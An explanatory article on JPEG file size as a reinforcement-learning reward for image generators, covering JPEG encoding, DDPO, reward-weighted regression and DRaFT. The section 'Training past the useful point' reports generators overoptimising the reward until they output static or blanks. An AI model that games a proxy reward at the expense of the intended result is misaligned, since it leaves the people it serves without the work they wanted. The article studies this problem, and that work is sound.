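# JPEG file size as a reward for training image generators by reinforcement learning

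## Image generators, rewards and what determines JPEG file size

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Engineers first train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures so that its output resembles them. Many then train it a second time by reinforcement learning. The generator produces pictures, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high scores more common. The reward may come from a model that predicts human ratings, or from any other calculation that takes a finished picture and returns a number.

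This second round of training raises the question of whether a generator given only a number to increase changes in the direction that number measures, and what else changes. The question is hard to settle with a predictor of human ratings, because nobody knows exactly which features of a picture the predictor responds to. Researchers have therefore often used a much simpler reward, the size of the picture as a JPEG file. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced this reward in two forms, one favouring small files and the other large ones, and other groups have since reused both.

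### How the generators make a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related families. Yang and Mandt (2026) review both in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* and describe them together as a dominant approach to generating images, video and audio.

A diffusion model learns by repairing spoiled pictures. The training procedure takes a picture x₀, which to a computer is an array of numbers, and mixes it with random noise ε:

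xₜ = αₜ·x₀ + σₜ·ε

The index t measures how much the picture has been degraded by noise. At t = 0 the picture is intact. As t grows, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows, until almost only noise remains. The network is given xₜ and t and trained to estimate the clean picture with as little squared error as possible. As Yang and Mandt point out, the best possible estimate under this penalty is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to xₜ. This average is close to the original picture when there is little noise, but it is a blur when xₜ is almost pure noise, because a great many pictures could have led to it.

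Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler, the routine that drives the network, starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean picture, moves a small way towards that estimate, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. Each step is a random draw from a normal distribution. The network supplies the mean of that distribution from the current noisy picture, the step number and the prompt, and the sampler fixes its spread in advance. A run of fifty steps is a chain of fifty random draws, and a program can compute the probability density of each draw exactly. It cannot feasibly compute the density of the finished picture, because that would require a sum over every chain that could have ended there. Black and colleagues therefore base their training method on the densities of the individual draws.

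Flow matching replaces the chain of repairs with a path. In its commonest form the spoiled picture lies on a straight line between the clean picture and the noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity ε − x₀. The network sees only xₜ and t, and learns to predict the velocity, averaged over all the pairs of picture and noise whose lines pass through that point. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0. With ten equal steps, it subtracts one tenth of the predicted velocity each time. (Much of the flow-matching literature numbers time the other way, with noise at 0.)

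Diffusion and flow models are mathematically equivalent when the noise is normally distributed, up to a rescaling of time and the choice of noise schedule. Each step of a diffusion sampler of the kind just described includes a random choice, and reinforcement learning can make those choices more or less likely. A plain flow sampler is random only in its initial noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture.

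Both training rules only make the generator's output more like the training pictures, and neither contains a term for usefulness or file size.

### The reward objective

Reinforcement learning replaces that aim with a different one. Write c for a prompt, p(c) for the list of prompts that the experimenter has chosen, θ for the network's weights, and p_θ(x₀ | c) for the distribution of finished pictures that the generator produces for a prompt. The quantity to maximise is

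J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ], with c drawn from p(c) and x₀ drawn from p_θ(x₀ | c)

Here r is the reward and E is the long-run average. In practice, a program estimates J by repeatedly drawing a prompt, generating a picture and computing its reward, then averaging the rewards. Suppose four pictures of a fox are 110, 95, 70 and 125 kB, and the reward is minus the file size in kB. The estimate of J is then −100, and training should change θ so that the next batch averages, say, −97.

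A reward based on file size does not depend on the prompt c, so a blank rectangle receives the same reward for "a fox" as for "a castle". Because J is the average reward, a generator could maximise it by returning the single highest-scoring picture for every prompt. Nothing in the objective favours variety. Any variety or faithfulness to the prompt that survives training must come from something else, such as the limits of the training procedure or an added penalty.

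Black (2023), in the blog post *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, defines the compressibility reward as minus the picture's file size in kilobytes when saved as a JPEG, and the incompressibility reward as the file size itself. The research paper of the same name fixes the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels, so that file size depends only on what the picture contains.

This definition is still in use. Bytedance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.jpeg_compressibility* (2026), part of a library for training generators, adapts Black's code. It saves each picture as a JPEG at quality 95 and divides the file size in bytes by 1,000. For the compressibility reward, it then flips the sign and divides by 500. Dividing by 500 changes the scale of the reward but not the ranking of pictures.

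File size is also a black-box reward. A program can compute it for any picture, but the computation gives no gradient, so it doesn't show which small changes to the pixels would improve the score. TorchJPEG, a software library with a function for measuring JPEG size, includes a warning that the output is not differentiable. This is because file size is a whole number of bytes, so a tiny change to one pixel either leaves it the same or makes it jump. A training method that treats the reward as a black box has to learn from the scores of finished pictures.

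### How JPEG turns a picture into bytes

JPEG is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, a committee formed in 1986. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) approved the group's standard six years later, and ITU's *Information Technology* (1992) describes the full procedure. The ordinary version of the procedure has five stages.

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one number for brightness and two for colour. The usual conversion, which is not part of the JPEG standard itself, calculates brightness as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The two colour numbers record how far blue and red differ from that brightness. Human eyes see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so most encoders then halve the resolution of the two colour channels in each direction. A 512×512 picture becomes one 512×512 brightness array and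 two 256×256 colour arrays.

The encoder next splits each array into 8×8 blocks and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero. It then transforms each block separately.

The third stage is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. If s(x, y) is the value at column x and row y, the amount of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

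S(u, v) = ¼·C(u)·C(v)·Σ s(x, y)·cos((2x+1)uπ/16)·cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over all 64 positions, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The coefficient S(0, 0) is eight times the average of the block. Engineers call it the DC coefficient, a term from electrical engineering. The other 63, the AC coefficients, measure variation within the block, from slow gradients to a fine checkerboard. In a flat block all 63 are zero, because each wave pattern has as much above zero as below it. The transform by itself loses nothing: 64 numbers go in and 64 come out.

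A JPEG file loses information during quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. ITU prescribes no default table, but one example table is very widely used. Its steps for brightness are 16 for the DC coefficient and 99 for the finest pattern, which common software reduces to 2 and 10 at quality 95. At that setting, the encoder discards a coefficient of 4 for the finest pattern, because 0.4 rounds to zero, but stores a coefficient of 30 as 3. Larger steps for finer patterns put most of the error where viewers are least likely to notice it.

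Entropy coding, the last stage, packs the rounded numbers into bits, with short codes for common values and long codes for rare ones. The encoder stores each DC coefficient as its difference from the one in the preceding block of the same channel. It reads the AC coefficients in a zig-zag order from coarse to fine, which tends to collect the zeros at the end. Each non-zero coefficient gets a single code for both the number of zeros before it and its rough size, followed by extra bits for its sign and exact value. Once only zeros remain, the encoder writes a short end-of-block code.

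Under the standard's example code tables, some blocks take far more bits than others. A flat brightness block with the same shade as the block before it takes 6 bits for its 64 pixels, 2 for the DC difference of zero and 4 for the end-of-block code. If noise leaves all 63 AC coefficients with magnitudes between 4 and 7, each takes a 3-bit code and 3 extra bits. That makes 378 bits, 63 times the total for the flat block, without counting the block's average. Stronger noise takes even more, since a single coefficient of magnitude 32 to 63 with no zeros before it takes 13 bits. A smooth gradient takes few bits because a few coarse patterns describe it well, but a sharp edge takes more because it spreads over many patterns.

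Takagi, Ishizaki and Maeda (2023), in *JPEG Information Regularized Deep Image Prior for Denoising*, added increasingly strong random noise to photographs and found that JPEG size rose steadily with it. They used this in a noise-removal method that fits an untrained network to a single noisy photograph. The network reproduces the content before the noise, so training has to stop in time, and they used the growth in the output's JPEG size to decide when. On a standard set of test photographs with a noise level of 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale, stopping this way scored 27.3 decibels of similarity to the clean picture, compared with 21.7 when the network ran to the end and 27.8 at the best stopping point, chosen in hindsight.

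Any use of file size as a reward faces the problem that JPEG size rises with noise but also with fur, foliage and brickwork, and size alone doesn't show which caused the increase. The stopping rule used by Takagi and colleagues therefore adds a term for the mismatch with the noisy photograph to a term for the squared file size, and picks the point where the sum is lowest. Without the mismatch term, the rule would select the emptiest output.

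### The smallest file and the largest

Because the code tables are public, the best possible score for small files can be calculated. One example is a 512×512 picture of uniform mid-grey, encoded with the example code tables and with colour at half resolution.

The brightness array holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 blocks, which take 6 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. The two colour arrays hold 32 × 32 = 1,024 blocks each, or 2,048 together. The colour code tables use 2 bits for a zero DC difference and 2 bits for the end-of-block code, so each colour block takes 4 bits and all 2,048 take 8,192 bits. The whole image therefore takes 32,768 bits, or 4,096 bytes (about 4.1 kB).

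The file also has to include the tables a decoder needs, which take 412 bytes for the four code tables and 128 bytes for the two quantisation tables. Markers and short headers bring the overhead to roughly 0.6 kB and the whole file to about 4.7 kB. The same picture would take 786 kB uncompressed. A uniform picture in another colour takes a few more bytes, because the first block of each channel has to encode its shade. An encoder that built its own code tables for the picture could make the file somewhat smaller.

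The compressibility reward, measured in minus kilobytes, has a maximum of about −4.7, which a blank picture reaches. For the opposite reward, which favors large files, it is clear before training that the best picture is some form of noise, with strong variation in every block and at every frequency. The exact maximum is harder to write down because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and a large coefficient in one pattern leaves less room for the others.

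### Why file size makes a good test

File size is attractive as a reward mainly because its optimum is known in advance. When a generator rewarded for small files begins to drop backgrounds and smooth out textures, an observer can tell that it is moving towards that optimum and how far it still has to go. This isn't possible with a learned predictor of beauty, because no one knows which pictures would score highest on it.

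File size also takes little compute to measure, which matters when one training run needs many thousands of scores. It involves no learned scoring model with quirks the generator might exploit, so a strange result must come from the objective itself or the training method rather than from an error in such a model.

Prompting is not an easy way to control file size either. A generator learns what words mean from captions, and captions rarely state a picture's file size, as Black and colleagues observe. The generator has therefore not learned to respond to "12 kB" in a prompt. Prompting can fail even for properties that captions could easily describe. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias at the End of the Score* that generators often fail to produce extremely dark or bright backgrounds through prompting alone. If average file size falls sharply during training while the prompts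 stay the same, the reward is the obvious explanation.

Training can damage a generator in ways unrelated to the reward, so a second reward, for larger files, is a useful check. Suppose a faulty training method blurs every picture. Blurred pictures make small files, so a run that rewards compressibility would appear to succeed. The same fault cannot also produce larger files. Changing only the sign of the reward therefore shows whether the reward is causing the change in file size.

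File size is not a very useful goal. Hardly anyone wants the blank picture that minimizes it, and someone who wants small files can lower the JPEG quality setting.

### The optimum with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Since the unrestricted optimum is a blank for every prompt, or noise for every prompt, many training methods add a restraint. They keep a copy of the generator as it was before reward training, the reference model, and charge the new generator for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

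E[ r(x) ] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the new distribution of pictures, p_ref is that of the reference model, and β sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution:

p(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that the distribution on the right maximizes the objective, call it p*. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*.

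The best restrained generator multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. When the reward is based on file size, β is measured in kilobytes. At β = 20 kB, every 20 kB saved multiplies a picture's relative odds by e, about 2.7.

As an invented example, suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes detailed pictures of 120 kB with probability 0.60, plain ones of 60 kB with probability 0.39, and near-blank ones of 20 kB with probability 0.01. For the compressibility reward at β = 20 kB, the three products are 0.60·exp(−6) ≈ 0.0015, 0.39·exp(−3) ≈ 0.0194 and 0.01·exp(−1) ≈ 0.0037. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table.

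| Generator | Detailed (120 kB) | Plain (60 kB) | Near-blank (20 kB) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 96 kB |
| Compressibility, β = 20 kB | 6% | 79% | 15% | 58 kB |
| Compressibility, β = 10 kB | 0.2% | 42% | 58% | 37 kB |
| Incompressibility, β = 20 kB | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 118 kB |

With the higher β, the generator mostly makes plain pictures, which the reference model already made in large numbers. This is arguably what a person who asked for smaller files would have hoped for. Halving β makes near-blank pictures the majority, up from one in a hundred. The two rows use the same reward and reference model and differ only in β, which sets the penalty for departing from the reference model.

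The opposite reward seems milder at β = 20 kB because the reference model already favoured detailed pictures and because the example leaves out rare pictures with very large files. If the reference model also made a fourth sort of picture, pure static of 300 kB, once in a million attempts, static would make up about 1.3% of the output at β = 20 kB and 99% at β = 10 kB. Exponential weights can raise something extremely rare to dominance within a narrow range of β, although they can never create a picture to which the reference model gives zero probability.

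The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the reward by 500, as Bytedance does, has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by 500. It also depends on the number of rounds, since a second round of the same reweighting, starting from the output of the first, leads to the same distribution as one round at half the β.

The formula gives the target distribution, but a generator cannot reach it in one step, because no one can list every possible picture with its probability. Training methods approximate it from samples, with varying accuracy. Black and colleagues included one method that uses these exponential weights directly, though they invert β, so a larger value gives the reward more influence. The method generates pictures, weights each by its exponentiated reward, and repeats ordinary diffusion training on the weighted set. In reinforcement learning generally,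 this kind of weighting approximately maximises reward under a limit on KL divergence. The guarantee is weaker for diffusion models, because the ordinary training loss is only a bound on the probability of a picture.

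## The first experiment: Stable Diffusion trained on file size, 2023

Black and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published it in 2024. They compared two approaches, reweighting pictures by their exponentiated reward and their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). With both approaches, they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available diffusion model from 2022, to produce small JPEG files in one run and large ones in another. They also tried two learned rewards, a predictor of aesthetic ratings and a vision-language model that judged whether a picture matched its prompt.

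The generator is now old, and the paper matters mostly because it introduced a test and a method that later work often uses for comparison.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a series of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to a new state, and the agent receives rewards along the way. DDPO treats diffusion sampling as such a task, with steps that count down from T, where the image is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished.

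| Term in reinforcement learning | What it is in DDPO |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy picture xₜ |
| Action | The slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁ that the sampler draws next |
| Policy | The normal distribution p_θ(xₜ₋₁ \| xₜ, c) from which it draws |
| Reward | r(x₀, c) for the step that produces the finished picture, 0 for every earlier step |

Each action becomes the next state, so all the randomness lies in the initial noise and the draws at each step. If a chain ends in a 70 kB picture, the compressibility reward is −70, and DDPO assigns that reward to every step in the chain, whether the step fixed the composition or sharpened the fur. Only averaging over many chains separates helpful draws from irrelevant ones.

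Stable Diffusion runs the chain on a compact representation of the picture, four grids of 64 × 64 numbers, so each xₜ contains 16,384 numbers. A separate decoder network turns the final grids into a 512 × 512 pixel picture. A program computes the file size only after decoding, and DDPO needs no gradient through the decoder or the JPEG encoder.

With μ_θ for the mean of a draw and τₜ for its spread, the exact density of the draw is given by

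log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2τₜ²) + constant

Once the sampler has made its draw, every quantity on the right is known. For the finished picture, the sum over all possible chains takes the form of an integral:

p_θ(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T)·p_θ(x_T₋₁ | x_T, c) ··· p_θ(x₀ | x₁, c) dx₁ ··· dx_T

With 50 steps, the integral runs over 50 × 16,384 = 819,200 variables, and the means inside it come from a neural network, so no formula simplifies it. DDPO avoids the integral by working with complete chains, whose probability is the product of the initial noise density and the density of each step.

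### From rewards to a gradient

The average reward J is the reward of each possible chain multiplied by the chain's probability, summed over all chains. Changing the weights θ changes the probabilities and leaves the reward of any given picture alone. For any probability p, the gradient ∇p equals p·∇log p, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The initial noise does not depend on θ and drops out, which leaves

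∇J = E[ r(x₀, c)·Σ ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the chain. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, and Black and colleagues call the version of their method that uses it DDPO-SF. The reward enters only as a multiplier, which is why a black-box reward such as file size is enough.

For a normal distribution, the gradient of each logarithm is xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ divided by τₜ² and backpropagated through the network to its weights. The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added, so training shifts the network's mean in the direction of the noise that preceded high rewards.

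A made-up generator with a single step and a single number, drawn with mean 0 and spread 1, shows how this works and how easily it goes wrong. Suppose the first draw is 0.8 and gives a 90 kB picture, and the second is −0.6 and gives a 110 kB picture. The compressibility reward is the negative of the file size, so multiplying each draw by its reward and averaging gives (0.8 × (−90) + (−0.6) × (−110)) / 2 = −3. The mean therefore moves down, towards the draw that produced the larger file. This error would average out over enough draws, but each draw requires generating a whole picture.

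The usual fix is to replace the reward with the advantage. The average reward is −100 and the spread is 10, so the two advantages are +1 and −1, and the estimate becomes (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. This moves the mean up, towards the smaller file. Rewarding large files instead changes the sign of both advantages, and the estimate becomes −0.7.

Black and colleagues computed the average and spread separately for each prompt. Some animals probably give larger files than others however they are drawn. A leopard in long grass, for example, probably gives a larger file than a jellyfish in dark water. Against a common average, every leopard would score badly for compressibility and every jellyfish would score well, so the scores would give no guidance on how to draw either. Because each training round had fewer pictures than there were prompts, the program kept running statistics for each prompt across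 rounds.

Normalising also cancels the reward's units, so scores in bytes, in kilobytes or divided by 500 all lead to the same advantages. Scale matters a lot when the reward is combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it makes no difference here.

### Reusing samples, and clipping

The score-function estimator is valid only for chains drawn from the current generator. After one update the generator has changed, and strictly the whole batch is out of date. That is wasteful, since making a picture takes fifty steps through a large network. The other version of the method, DDPO-IS, gets several updates from each batch by importance sampling. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio

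ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where p_old is the generator that made the batch. If the updated generator is twice as likely to make a particular draw, that draw counts double, as it would have turned up twice as often in a fresh batch.

The correction is itself approximate. Earlier steps have changed as well, so the updated generator would reach different noisy pictures xₜ in the first place, and a ratio for one step takes no account of that. The approximation holds while the two generators are close together. To keep them close, Black and colleagues adopted the clipping rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For a step in a chain with advantage A, training maximises

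min( ρₜ·A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. Suppose A is positive. Raising the probability of the draw increases this expression until ρₜ reaches 1 + ε, after which the expression is flat and the step contributes no gradient. With a negative A, the same happens when ρₜ has fallen to 1 − ε. Other applications of PPO usually set ε at 0.1 or 0.2. Black and colleagues found that diffusion models needed a far smaller range and used 0.0001 throughout.

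Clipping limits how much the generator changes within a round, but not how much it changes over many rounds. Each new round sets p_old to the current generator, so the permitted range moves with it. After a few hundred rounds, the generator can be very far from where it started. DDPO as run in 2023 had no KL penalty or any other term that compared the generator with the original Stable Diffusion.

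### Reward-weighted regression

The rival approach, reward-weighted regression (RWR), treats the making of a picture as one decision. The state is the prompt, and the action is the entire finished picture. A policy gradient for that decision would need the density of the finished picture, which nobody can compute, so RWR puts the ordinary diffusion training loss in its place:

loss = Σ w(x₀, c)·‖x₀ − x̂_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

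Here x̂_θ is the network's estimate of the clean picture, w is the weight set by the picture's reward, and the sum is over generated pictures with fresh noise added. In practice the error at each noise level also has its own factor. One variant uses the exponential weights described earlier, scaled to add up to one. The other, called RWR-sparse, keeps only pictures whose reward is above a chosen percentile and weights them equally. The training code released by Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) runs both variants as a loop that generates a set of pictures, scores them, trains on the most recent set, and starts again.

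According to Black, the two approximations noted earlier, in the weighting and in the diffusion loss, significantly hurt RWR's performance. The methods also differ in their training data: DDPO trains the network on the noisy pictures that the sampler passed through, whereas RWR adds new noise to the finished picture and trains on the result. RWR can also only imitate pictures, as the four fox pictures from the previous section illustrate. The RWR weights in the table are based on the assumption that every 20 kB saved multiplies the weight by e.

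| File size | Advantage in DDPO | Weight in RWR | Weight in RWR-sparse, top quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 kB | −0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 95 kB | +0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 70 kB | +1.48 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 125 kB | −1.23 | 0.04 | 0 |

DDPO makes the steps that produced the 125 kB picture less likely. RWR still weakly trains the generator to reproduce that picture, and RWR-sparse does not train on it. Neither form of RWR has a loss term that pushes the generator away from a bad picture.

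### The set-up

For the two file-size rewards, Black and colleagues used prompts of the form "a(n) [animal]". The program chose each animal at random, with equal probability, from the 398 animals among the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
| Picture size | 512 × 512 pixels |
| Denoising steps | 50 |
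| Pictures per round, DDPO | 256 |
| Updates per round | 1 for DDPO-SF, 4 for DDPO-IS |
| Clip range | 0.0001 |
| Rewards | Normalised separately for each prompt |
| Length of run | About 50,000 scored pictures |
| Time | About four hours on a TPU pod |

A TPU pod is a cluster of Google's specialised processors. A run of 50,000 pictures is about 195 rounds of DDPO, or about 126 pictures per animal. Each round averages fewer than two pictures for every three animals, which is why DDPO keeps running statistics.

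The model card for *ddpo-incompressibility*, which Black released under the account name kvablack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, specifies an "eta" of 1 for the sampler. Eta controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. This setting is essential to DDPO because at an eta of 0 the sampler adds no noise, each step is fully determined by the one before it, and the step densities on which DDPO depends no longer exist.

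Most people could not run the experiment because it took four hours on a cluster. Black later published a second implementation that trains only small added weight matrices (LoRA) and runs on a single graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory. Bytedance's reward code, described earlier, is derived from this implementation.

### What happened to the pictures

Both rewards moved file size in the intended direction. Black and colleagues plotted average reward against the number of pictures scored, and the two versions of DDPO finished clearly above the two versions of RWR on both file-size tasks and the aesthetic task. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, which they attributed to its larger number of updates. The two weighting schemes for RWR performed about equally. The text reports this ranking but not the final file sizes in kilobytes, so the experiment is better evidence for the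 direction of change and the ranking of the methods than for the amount of change.

The pictures changed in ways that follow from how JPEG works. Rewarding small files removed the backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained, while rewarding large files added high-frequency noise and sharp edges.

The prompts didn't ask for either change; they were the same bare animal names in both runs. The program returned one number per picture, with no indication of which parts of the picture accounted for the bytes. Black shows results for nine animals using the same random seed for the original and trained models, so they all start from identical noise. This makes it easier to attribute the differences to training, since a different seed can also leave a background empty.

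DDPO reinforced draws that happened to precede smaller files, and plainer backgrounds were evidently common among the variations Stable Diffusion already produced. The result therefore does not show that the generator learned about JPEG. The reweighting example in the previous section behaves similarly when the penalty is high.

### Whether DDPO is the better optimiser

Black and colleagues concluded that treating denoising as a series of decisions (DDPO) works better than weighting the ordinary training loss (RWR). Their graphs support the ranking, but the two methods also differed in how often they collected new pictures. RWR collected 10,000 per round and DDPO collected 256, so over 50,000 pictures RWR refreshed its training data five times and DDPO about 195 times. This difference alone might explain DDPO's better results, because a generator that trains on its recent output can build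 on each small improvement instead of imitating an earlier version of itself.

The difference arose because policy gradients require samples from the current generator, while weighted regression was designed to work with older ones. It left two possible explanations for the result, so Black and colleagues ran another experiment to separate them. They varied how often RWR alternated between sampling and training, from a single round with all the pictures collected at the start to many short rounds. More frequent alternation improved the results up to a point and then made them worse. RWR did not reach DDPO's final level at any setting.

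Freshness therefore explains only part of the gap. It is less clear why very short rounds hurt RWR. A likely reason is that exponential weights concentrate on the best few pictures, so when the set is small, the network trains repeatedly on a handful of them.

The experiment does not separate the effects of the other differences between DDPO and one-step methods. DDPO uses exact step densities, trains on noisy pictures that the sampler visited, and pushes the model away from poor results as well as towards good ones. Any of these could account for most of the remaining gap in performance. Testing this would require changing one at a time, for instance by adding negative weights to a one-step method. Black and colleagues credit the multi-step formulation and may well be right, but their comparison shows only that DDPO as a whole did better.

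The number of scored pictures was a reasonable basis for comparison, because each score requires a new picture, and generating a picture takes much more compute than scoring it. Total compute is harder to compare because, according to Black and colleagues, RWR ran on an older generation of TPU than DDPO.

The ranking also may not hold for broader prompts, because each of the 398 used here follows the same template and names one animal. *PRDP* (Deng et al., 2024) reports that existing reinforcement learning methods for training image generators become unstable at large scale, and it presents its own method as the first to stay stable with a black-box reward on large prompt sets. DDPO's success on short animal prompts is compatible with that report, since a method that optimises better on a narrow task can still fail on a broad one.

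### Training past the useful point

When Black and colleagues continued training for large files, the generator stopped producing pictures of animals and ended up producing high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. Black reports that in all the tasks, the generator eventually destroyed any meaningful content to raise the reward. The paper's project website shows examples for both small and large files.

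This is a pure case of overoptimisation. The file-size reward was accurate, since static does make a large JPEG, and the training procedure worked as designed. But neither the reward nor DDPO included a term for keeping the animals recognisable. The animals survived the early rounds only because the generator had not yet moved far from Stable Diffusion, which draws animals when prompted to.

To avoid this, Black and colleagues looked at each method's checkpoints, the saved versions of the generator, and picked by eye the last one before the pictures became noticeably worse. The paper's example pictures come from these checkpoints. A KL penalty was the obvious alternative, but they cited earlier work suggesting that such penalties may in practice do no more than stopping early does.

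The released models indicate how early that was. The card for *ddpo-compressibility* lists 60 rounds of 256 pictures, or 15,360 pictures. For the opposite reward, kvablack lists only 20 rounds, or 5,120 pictures, about 13 per animal. At the pace of the main experiments, training would have taken roughly 75 minutes for small files and 25 minutes for large ones. If these checkpoints were chosen by the same rule as the pictures in the paper, the generator rewarded for large files was close to its limit after about a tenth of the 50,000 pictures.

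One plausible reason for the difference is that generation begins with noise. A generator can make larger files by removing less of that noise, but to make very small ones it has to leave out everything it has learned to draw. The two runs also had to change file size by very different amounts. No published measurement settles the question.

Rewarding small files produced neat, simplified animals on empty backgrounds for a while, but further training ruined the pictures. The neat ones come from checkpoints that a person chose because the animal was still there, so they are limited evidence that the reward alone leads to tidy simplification. The training objective did not include keeping the animal in the picture, and the person judged that by eye, without a score.

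The reward curves have the opposite weakness. Nobody selected among them, but a page of static earns full credit. On the task of making large files, a method that reaches static sooner ranks higher, and the later parts of its curve may well come from pictures that no one would keep. Optimising better in this sense is an advantage only to someone who also knows when to stop training. The released checkpoints suggest no general rule for when to stop, since one ran three times as long as the other with the same generator and prompts.

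### New prompts, and a fault in a different reward

Black and colleagues tested whether training on animals changes how the generator draws subjects outside the training prompts, but only with the aesthetic reward. They trained on 45 common animals, and the change of style carried over to other animals and to everyday objects. They did not measure this for file size, where the training prompts already included all 398 animals. The cards for the two released models mention only "some generalization to other prompts", with no figures.

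Nobody had tested whether the effect on file size carried over widely to other prompts. It plausibly would, because the reward does not depend on the prompt, and an empty background saves as many bytes behind a teapot as behind a fox. The aesthetic result is weak evidence for this, especially given what happened to the aesthetic reward.

In July 2023 a user of the newer code, seashell123 (2023), reported in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* that the results did not match the paper. The new runs did not produce the stylised line drawings that the published aesthetic model drew. The user's run also started at a score of about 5.5, already above the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended. Black replied that he had encountered the same problem and traced it to the hardware's arithmetic.

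The aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes its input from CLIP, a larger model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The original experiments ran on TPUs, which by default multiply in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For the same test picture, CLIP's outputs on TPUs and on other hardware had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. When Black tried the less precise predictor on pictures with known ratings, it gave the ugliest meme about the same score as the most beautiful painting. He described the paper's aesthetic results as "totally wrong".

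The fault did not affect the measurement of file size, because a JPEG encoder uses no neural network and a file's size does not depend on the number format a TPU uses to multiply. The generator ran on the same hardware, but any imprecision there would only have altered the pictures slightly, and the program would still have measured their file sizes correctly.

Black announced that he would rerun the aesthetic experiments and update the paper. In September 2023 he also reran the aesthetic experiment in the newer code, after fixing an unrelated error in how it combined gradients, and got better results. Two further revisions of the paper followed, in October 2023 and January 2024. Because of the faulty implementation, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, took their figures for DDPO from correspondence with its authors. They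 report an aesthetic score of 7.4, on a scale from 1 to 10, after 50,000 scored pictures.

Before the fault was discovered, the line drawings seemed to reveal which pictures the predictor rated as more aesthetic. Black said so in the main text of his blog post, but a footnote conceded that the scoring model had been incorrect. DDPO had raised the score as intended, and nothing in the training run showed that the score wasn't measuring what it was supposed to. Anyone who doubts a file-size reward can check it by saving the picture and counting the bytes.

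## Training through a differentiable version of JPEG, 2023

A file's size is easy to check, but it gives DDPO only one number per picture to learn from. In September 2023, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), a method for rewards that have a gradient. It computes how the reward would change with each pixel, traces this back through the sampling steps to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to raise the reward. To train for compressible pictures with DRaFT, they had to replace file size with a different score.

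### Backpropagation through the sampler

DRaFT normally runs with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the setting that makes DDPO impossible. The finished picture is then a fixed function of the initial noise x_T, the prompt c and the weights θ, and the objective is

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

This is still the average reward, but every operation inside "sample" is differentiable, including the decoder that turns Stable Diffusion's compact grids into pixels, so the chain rule gives the gradient for each picture separately. For a 512×512 colour picture, the reward has 786,432 derivatives, one per colour value, whereas DDPO gets a single score.

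Backpropagation needs a lot of memory because it uses the network's intermediate results from all 50 steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, developed a closely related method, AlignProp, and estimated that it would need about a terabyte for one picture. Both groups trained only LoRA matrices, which roughly halved the memory needed. They also used gradient checkpointing, in which the program keeps a few results and recomputes the rest when needed. With both measures, AlignProp fitted into about 15 GB.

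### Why shorter chains worked better

Clark and colleagues got better results by cutting the backward pass short. Their variant DRaFT-K still runs all 50 sampling steps but sends the gradient back through only the last K. On HPSv2, a predictor of human preferences, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 before this training and 0.303 after 10,000 updates with full backpropagation. The score was 0.312 with K = 30, 0.343 with K = 10, 0.350 with K = 5 and 0.347 with K = 1.

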